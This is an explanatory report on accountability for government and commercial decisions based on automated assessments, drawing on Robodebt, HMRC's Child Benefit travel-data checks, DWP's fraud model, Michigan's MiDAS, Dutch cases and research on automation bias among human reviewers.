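# Accountability for Decisions That Rely on Automated Assessments of Evidence and Data

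## What does it mean to let a machine judge the facts?

An automated assessment is a finding, score, match or classification about a person or an event that software produces from data. Benefit offices use them to flag claims that may be fraudulent, and forensic laboratories use them to compare traces from a crime scene with a suspect's. Insurers use them to predict when a patient will be ready to go home, and employers use them to sort applicants. Some of the software applies a fixed rule that a person wrote, and some is a machine learning model, which derives its rule from the recorded outcomes of past cases.

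In all these settings, an institution treats the output as a reason to stop someone's payment, end their treatment, refuse them a job or bring a charge against them. When an output is wrong, the person affected wants to know who is accountable for the mistake. That is often hard to establish, partly because a phrase like "the computer decided it was fraud" can describe several different events.

### Data, assessment and decision

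The data are the records that go into the software. The assessment is the conclusion the software produces from them. The decision is what an institution then does to the person.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, runs most British working-age benefits, including the main one, Universal Credit. People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment arrives, and DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25. It uses a machine learning model to screen the requests for fraud. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, the data are the details of the claim at the time of the request, and the assessment is a probability that the request is fraudulent. An employee then looks at the available information on high-risk requests and makes the decision to approve or decline each one. A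 decision is automated if software makes it with no human involvement that could change the result, so the decision on a high-risk request is not automated, because the employee makes it and could decide either way.

The employee never sees the score and does not know that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low risk. Both measures should limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The employee can still correct a wrong result for one claimant but, without knowing that a model picked the case, will find it hard to notice if the model keeps picking the wrong people.

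Assessment and decision are not always clearly separate. When the model flags an honest claimant's request, the claimant typically waits a day longer for the money, even if the employee approves it, so the flag alone has an effect. ADM+S's *Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility*, a project at an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, studies how organisations divide decision-making between people and machines, and what counts as a decision.

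The distinction is still useful when something goes wrong. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families, who must live in the UK to qualify. In August 2025 it began a large exercise to find claimants who had moved abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes what happened. The data were airline records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The assessment was that a claimant had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The decision was to suspend the payments at once and write to the claimant for proof of residence.

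HMRC knew the records had limits. They show an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned overland through the Republic appeared never to have come back. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12 percent of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

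By late July 2026 HMRC had closed around 23,700 of these cases. About 14,400 of the claimants, or 61 percent, had been eligible all along, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026).

When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it had changed all three steps. It added sea and rail crossings to the data. It made the assessment less likely to be wrong by bringing back the early payroll check and excluding Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to the Republic. It also changed the decision step by giving people a month to reply before it suspended anything, which didn't require better software.

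### What it takes to hold someone to account

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives the word a narrower meaning that suits cases like these. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

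The actor is a person or an organisation. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal, a superior or even a journalist. Consequences range from fines and dismissal to bad publicity, and Bovens requires only that they be possible. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Auditors, for example, usually cannot punish anyone, but they can report their findings to a parliament that can.

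The Treasury Committee criticised HMRC's approach as cavalier in November 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons. The National Audit Office then investigated, and HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, accepted its findings and promised to carry out every recommendation. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments it had stopped. The National Audit Office found that by April 2026 HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 claimants.

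Explanation alone falls short of this standard. Bovens argues that publishing information helps a forum do its work but does not replace the forum. For example, Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department withheld the contents of 17 fields in its record of its fraud model, on the ground that fraudsters could use them, and nobody has a formal route to challenge that choice. Software that lists the factors behind a score also offers an explanation of a kind, but a program cannot face consequences.

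A forum can also ask for information and receive little. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), opposition member Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had sent for investigation and what proportion of those referrals officials had upheld. Lilian Greenwood replied for the government that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. Her reply is consistent with the department's record only if an employee's check on a flagged advance does not count as a fraud investigation.

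Accountability is distinct from moral responsibility and liability. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and what they could have done. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be penalised for a harm. The three often apply separately. A minister may have to account to Parliament for a clerk's error without deserving blame for it, and a company may have to pay damages although no individual in it did anything wrong. The words are also easy to confuse. Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, notes that Dutch has separate nouns for responsibility and accountability but builds both on the verb "to answer".

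Four parties recur in disputes about automated assessment:

- The developer builds or sells the system.
- The deployer uses it to make or inform decisions.
- The reviewer sees the output and may accept or reject it.
- The decision subject is the person whom the decision affects.

One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. DWP lists no outside supplier for its fraud model, so it is both developer and deployer. In the Child Benefit case, the Home Office matched the data, HMRC deployed the results and temporary staff handled the enquiries. When so many people contribute to an outcome, an outsider cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. HMRC had made this worse by putting no single senior official in charge, and operational staff agreed to move the payroll check without a formal risk assessment.

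The person affected by a decision usually knows the least about it. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people should learn when an automated tool has played a part in a decision about them, because otherwise they cannot use their rights.

### How an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Suppose that a benefit office receives 100,000 claims and that 1 percent of them are fraudulent. Its software catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claims. Those sound like good figures. They produce this result:

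| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The software sorts 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so its maker can truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. Yet only 900 of the 5,850 claims it flags, about 15 percent, are fraudulent. The other 4,950 are false positives, or claims flagged wrongly.

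Most flags are wrong because fraud is rare. There are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among honest claims produces more flags than a high detection rate among fraudulent ones. The share of flags that are right is the number of frauds caught divided by the number of all flags, or (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05). Only the 0.01 and the 0.99 depend on how common fraud is, but changing them greatly changes the result. If 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, two out of three flags from the same software would be right. If 0.1 percent were, fewer than one in fifty would be. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since a program that never flagged anybody would be 99 percent accurate here while catching no fraud.

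The software is still useful for choosing which files to open. An office that checked 5,850 claims at random would expect to find about 58 frauds, but by checking the flagged claims it finds 900, more than 15 times as many. A flag is a poor reason to stop someone's money, however, because doing so would cut off more than five honest claimants for every fraudster. Whether a 15 percent hit rate is acceptable therefore depends on what the deployer does with the flags.

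Figures this complete are rarely available for real systems. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the department's fraud model, reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. It does not give the share of flags that were wrong, which cannot be worked out from the ratio alone. If 1 percent of all requests are fraudulent, about 3 percent of flags are right; if 10 percent are fraudulent, 29 percent of flags are right. Peter Schofield (2025), then the department's permanent secretary, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that it has no programme to measure the exact proportion. Staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, but that figure is of little help without the total number of flags.

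Another problem is that the department counts a flag as correct if the employee then declines the request, so an employee who turns down a flagged but honest claimant improves the model's score.

False positives also affect some groups more than others. DWP found that the model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, while its flags on the older group were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. It flagged people who were not UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals and was right about equally often for both, so an honest foreign claimant faced more than twice the risk of a needless check. The department concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination and said it would retrain the model.

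Results may also be worse in regular use than in a pilot. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, concerns a different tool, which selects Housing Benefit claims for review. Two in three of the high-risk cases involved a wrong payment in the pilot, but one in three did over three years of real use. In the Child Benefit exercise, the ineligible share also fell, from 54 percent in the pilot to 38 percent in the rollout by the auditors' estimate, although they caution that changes in the process make the two figures hard to compare.

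DWP is testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say only 21 percent of these reviews find a payment error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

### Three questions in dispute

Somebody has to choose how high a score must be before the software flags a claim. A higher cut-off spares more honest claimants but lets more fraud through. Criminal courts have a standard of proof for this trade-off, whereas a benefit office mostly sets its own, and the public record of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does not give the cut-off it uses. Even so, British courts convicted sub-postmasters on the strength of shortfalls reported by the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software. It remains unsettled who should set the standard of proof for a machine, and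 whether the same body may also build or use the machine.

People also disagree about whether an institution may use the data at all. HMRC had a legal power to obtain the travel records, and they helped it find thousands of people who were no longer eligible. But travellers gave those details to board a plane, and a booking is weak evidence of where someone lives. The dispute is about both permission and fitness for purpose, since an institution can have permission to use data that is unfit for its purpose.

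The hardest dispute is over who is accountable when people defer to a system's output. DWP consistently tells its critics that a member of staff always makes the decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that an official can remain formally responsible while in practice relying on the machine, especially under time pressure. If a reviewer with a long queue and little training accepts a wrong flag, the fault might lie with the reviewer, the deployer that set the workload, or the developer whose system produced the flag.

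## What makes the data behind an automated decision legitimate?

As HMRC's Child Benefit exercise showed, permission to use data is only one part of legitimacy. Five tests cover most of the disputes:

- Did the institution obtain the data lawfully, and for a purpose that fits the new use?
- Are the data accurate?
- Are they relevant, meaning that they measure what the decision needs?
- Does their use treat different groups equally?
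- Can the decision subject see and contest them?

Data can pass any four of these tests and fail the fifth.

### Where the tests appear in law

EU law sets out the fullest tests of whether data is legitimate. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lists principles that every organisation handling personal data in the EU must follow. Article 10 of the 2024 AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

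| Test | GDPR, Article 5 | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful collection and purpose | Processing must be lawful, and new uses must be compatible with the original purpose | Developers must document where the data came from and why someone first collected them |
| Accuracy | Data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date | Data must be as complete and free of errors as possible |
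| Relevance | Data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary | Developers must state what they assume the data measure |
| Equal treatment | Processing must be fair | Data must be representative, and developers must look for and reduce bias |
| Ability to see and contest | Processing must be transparent, and the organisation must be able to show that it complies | No direct equivalent |

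Data can fail one test of legitimacy and pass the rest. A benefit office that buys phone location records may have no legal power to obtain them, even if the records show exactly where claimants live, the office checks everyone in the same way and claimants can dispute the results. An office might lawfully use payroll records but count one job as two because the employer's name is spelled in two ways. An accurate record can measure the wrong thing, as when an office uses a flight booking to decide where someone lives. An office that searches good records only in poor districts may be right about every fraud it finds but miss the same conduct elsewhere. And if claimants cannot learn what a decision was based on, they cannot show that it was wrong.

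Article 10 covers less than the table suggests. It applies to the data used to build a system, but many failures come from the records a deployer later feeds into it. Article 26 partly covers those records by requiring deployers to use relevant and representative input data where they control it. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt, the best-documented failure of this kind, used such software. The GDPR's principles are therefore the better standard for judging it, although no EU law applied in Australia.

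### How Robodebt created debts

Australia pays most working-age benefits through an agency called Centrelink, which the Department of Human Services ran at the time. The amount depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help when they need it. Between 2015 and 2019 the department used software to look for people who had declared too little income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, explained the method in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints:

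1. The department obtained from the tax office the total that each employer had reported paying a person, often for a whole financial year.
2. Software compared this total with the income the person had declared to Centrelink. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.
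4. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit for a fortnight, the department treated the difference as an overpayment. It could add a 10 percent penalty.
5. The department recovered the debt from current benefits, through repayment plans or from tax refunds, and sent debt collectors after people who did not respond.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. They declare this correctly, and the employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight.

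In a simplified example, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

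Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. The person was entitled to the full A$6,500 they received in benefits but is now told to repay almost all of it.

The annual total is accurate, and the method would have given the right result for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But the total is not relevant data, because the law required earnings to be assessed for each fortnight and an annual total does not show them. People on benefits are also unusually likely to have irregular earnings. This is particularly true of students, according to an expert report to the commission described on the policy site Austaxpolicy, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

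The department had matched tax and benefit data for years before Robodebt without this result. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt started from 866,857 discrepancies over three tax years and left the officer out wherever possible. It treated a discrepancy, which had previously prompted an inquiry, as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

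Many could not. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, but advised people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Some former recipients never saw the letter because it went to an old address. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

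### Who knew, and what it cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million, in addition to refunding the money and cancelling the debts. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew it was unlawful, and said that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

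The Royal Commission, which had far more documents, reached a harsher view. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, said no legislation was required, and falsely claimed that how income was assessed would not change. The commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the legal problem had been resolved.

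The government had several later chances to stop. Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by January 2017, and the commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. An outside law firm advised in a 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. The government gave up the practice only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The commission wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

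It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. In 2026 the commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it prepared the Cabinet submission, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

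According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and she later told the news agency AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In the narrow sense of accountability, a forum could question the officials, but it came years late and could impose few consequences on them.

The new evidence helped the people affected. Their lawyers appealed the 2021 settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is A$3,800 each. Gordon Legal, the law firm that brought the class action and now administers the settlement, expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual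 assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### What Australia has legislated since

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. It said agencies that use automated decisions should provide a clear path to review, publish plain explanations on their websites, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. As of early December 2026, Australia has no single legal framework of this kind.

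Australia has a patchwork of laws on automated decisions rather than a general framework. The Attorney-General's Department's 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, identified 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. The government said in 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead work on a general framework, but by early November it had given no date for a draft, according to a Vietnamese news report, Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), by independent MP Kate Chaney, describes a bill introduced on 7 September that would require transparency, human override of high-risk decisions and a right to a quick review. The bill was still before the lower house in November.

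Other legislation extends automation. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", including discretionary ones. Parliament passed the bill in August (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*).

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they leave to software or base substantially on it. The national privacy regulator, the OAIC, used its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) to consult on how this new duty should work. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the regulator looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that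 only four disclosed that they did so.

Parliament has also made a method of calculating income lawful after the fact. Before December 2020, Centrelink often received payslips that straddled two benefit fortnights, and it spread the pay evenly across the days they covered. A Parliament of Australia briefing calls this method, known as income apportionment, unlawful. It is less crude than Robodebt's averaging because the periods are shorter, but it also assumes steady earnings. The debts involved totalled A$4.31 billion and affected almost three million people, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025). A later Act validated the method for the period from July 1991 to December 2020, according to a Department of Social Services guide. The Act also set up debt waivers and a compensation scheme.

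The Act changed the answer to the first test, lawfulness, but not to the others. A government can often meet that test by passing a law, but passing a law does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar error two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with their employers'. In some cases the system spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so a person who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been working while claiming.

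MiDAS went further than Robodebt by producing findings of fraud as well as overpayment. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find fraud by default. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire shows intent.

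The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. Its first check covered 22,427 of them, and 93 percent were wrong. A wider review, published in 2017, found that the agency had wrongly accused people in 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated findings and in 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how much their involvement helped.

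Claimants sued the state, which argued that it could not owe them damages. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October.

### Nationality and neighbourhood in the Netherlands

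In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the problem was how officials used data that were often correct. From 2013, the tax authority used a machine learning model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance and choose which ones staff should check. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which people of any nationality can have. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it had not needed since 2014. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Even a correct entry for nationality exposed foreign parents to more scrutiny than Dutch parents in the same position,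 so the accuracy of the data was no defence.

The model was only one cause of the damage. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents with little reason for suspicion, and they read the law as requiring parents to repay a full year's allowance over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of families were wrongly told to repay money, often tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The biased selection of parents to check would have done less harm if the checks had been fair.

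A Dutch court had already stopped another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). It allowed public bodies to combine up to 17 categories of records, including work, tax, housing, debts and benefits, to find residents who might be committing fraud. An intermediary replaced names with codes, ran the data through a risk model and sent the matches to analysts at the social affairs ministry. The analysts could then report people to the participating agencies for possible investigation. The authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

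Civil society groups and two individual plaintiffs challenged the legislation, and the District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020 that it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state had good reason to fight benefit fraud and could use new technology to do so. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It also did not notify the people whose data went through the system. The court concluded that it could not check whether the intrusion was justified, or whether the focus on poor neighbourhoods led to discrimination. It did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

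SyRI failed because people could not see and contest how it worked, before anyone could establish whether it was accurate or treated people equally. The ruling is therefore stricter than it may appear, since the challengers did not have to prove the model wrong when the state had withheld the information they would have needed to do so.

### Explaining a score that is a trade secret

Private developers have a further reason for secrecy, since their formula may be valuable to a competitor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decides how far this commercial interest can limit an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, the information she received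 suggested that her credit standing was very good.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought this should include CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. For comparison, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

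The EU court held that people have a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it gave in their own case. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she could have checked the address and objected to its use.

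If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The intelligible explanation that the ruling requires helps CK find a mistake in her own data, but it may not reveal a mistake in the formula. To find a mistake there, she may have to depend on a regulator or judge with the time and skill to examine the formula.

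### Do fraud detection and secrecy justify weaker tests?

Deployers argue that data matching finds real fraud and error that staff would miss, and they have evidence for this. HMRC's exercise identified about 9,300 ineligible claimants among the cases it had closed by July 2026, and the DWP's model finds fraudulent advance requests more often than a random sample would. Staff cannot read every file with equal care when a benefit system has millions of claimants, and money paid to the wrong people is not available for others.

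The cases above don't refute this, but they show that a match is weak evidence of a debt or fraud, even when it is a good reason to investigate. Robodebt's planners assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. The Royal Commission thought that the roughly 20,000 manual reviews a year had probably already recovered most of the money, because they had started with the largest discrepancies. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself, but the scheme ended up costing more than that, so slower checks might well have been cheaper.

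Keeping an indicator secret may prevent gaming, depending on the indicator. A fraudster who knew that an office rarely checks requests below a certain amount could stay below it. But claimants cannot change their age to suit a model or alter what an employer has already told the tax office. The risk of gaming therefore does not justify a deployer in withholding every indicator.

In Robodebt, secrecy mostly hid the department's own mistake. Some people logged in and confirmed their annual income because it was right, without any warning that the software would then average it. If the letters had explained the calculation, anyone who had worked for half the year could have spotted the problem. The explanation probably wouldn't have made fraud easier.

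Confidential inspection, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, is better than blanket secrecy. It would suit the details that the DWP withheld from the public record of its fraud model, though the ruling does not bind British courts. But Robodebt exposed a weakness in it. Australia's Ombudsman examined that scheme in 2017, with access to its business rules, and reported that it raised accurate debts based on the available information. The department had helped shape the report, and Serena Wilson had misled the investigation. Over the life of the scheme, members of a tribunal that heard individual appeals, with a particular person's earnings in front of them, did recognise that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department corrected the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income.

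## Do people catch a machine's mistakes when they review its output?

Institutions that rely on automated assessments usually say that a person checks the output before it can harm anyone. The tribunal members who rejected individual Robodebt debts caught the error, but they could see the person's actual earnings and did not work for the department. Reviewers inside an institution often lack both advantages. In many experiments, reviewers accepted outputs that they could have seen were wrong, while in others they largely disregarded the software even when it was right.

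### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it did not flag. Researchers call the resulting mistakes errors of commission and omission. A benefits officer makes an error of commission by stopping an honest claimant's money because the software flagged the claim, and an error of omission by overlooking a forged payslip because the software raised no flag.

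An institution is more likely to hear about its errors of commission than its errors of omission, because people complain when their money stops but not when the office misses a fraud. An office may also send only flagged claims for review. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, no reviewer would then look at the 94,150 that the software did not flag, 100 of which were fraudulent.

### Flight simulators and mammograms

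The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students had to keep a simulated aircraft on target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could make mistakes.

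The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed 3.92 of those six instructions on average. They did so even though they thought the aid's instructions were only about 82 percent accurate, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

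Even so, the group with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right. So a deployer can truthfully report that software improved its results, even though its staff now miss things they would have noticed without it.

Professionals make the same errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating said to be from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

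| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy could be quite different in an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions at the start served to build its credibility. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also presumably far higher than a hospital would accept.

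Radiologists are prone to errors of omission too. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that tracked readers' eyes. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. Readers also spent less time looking at those cases, so part of the problem seems to be that they stop searching.

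### Why reviewers defer

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two are that the technology will meet only the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and systems work together, including the assumptions that automation does not influence human judgement, that reviewers have the authority to disagree, and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The remaining three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. The paper relies mostly on case histories, which show how review can fail but not how often it does.

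Workload is the most familiar reason reviewers miss a machine's mistakes. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

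People also learn to trust a system that is usually right. This is generally reasonable, but the EDPS warns that reviewers become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that employers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check the machine's work. Reviewers of a more accurate system may therefore be less attentive and worse at catching the few errors it still makes.

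Targets can make it safer for a reviewer to agree with the machine. The EDPS says that many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy. Staff targets are also at issue in the dispute over nH Predict, software that estimates how long American patients need care after leaving hospital. Even without a formal target, a reviewer may worry about having to explain an override if the machine turns out to have been right.

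A high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers are deferring to the machine. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an audit which found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendation of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the software, or it may have been right nearly every time. Distinguishing between these explanations requires cases where the correct answer is known.

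### Reviewers who did not simply defer

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on advice in the public sector. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

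The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm either, and they did not show the pattern of following stereotypes. The researchers ran the experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the result may not last or apply elsewhere.

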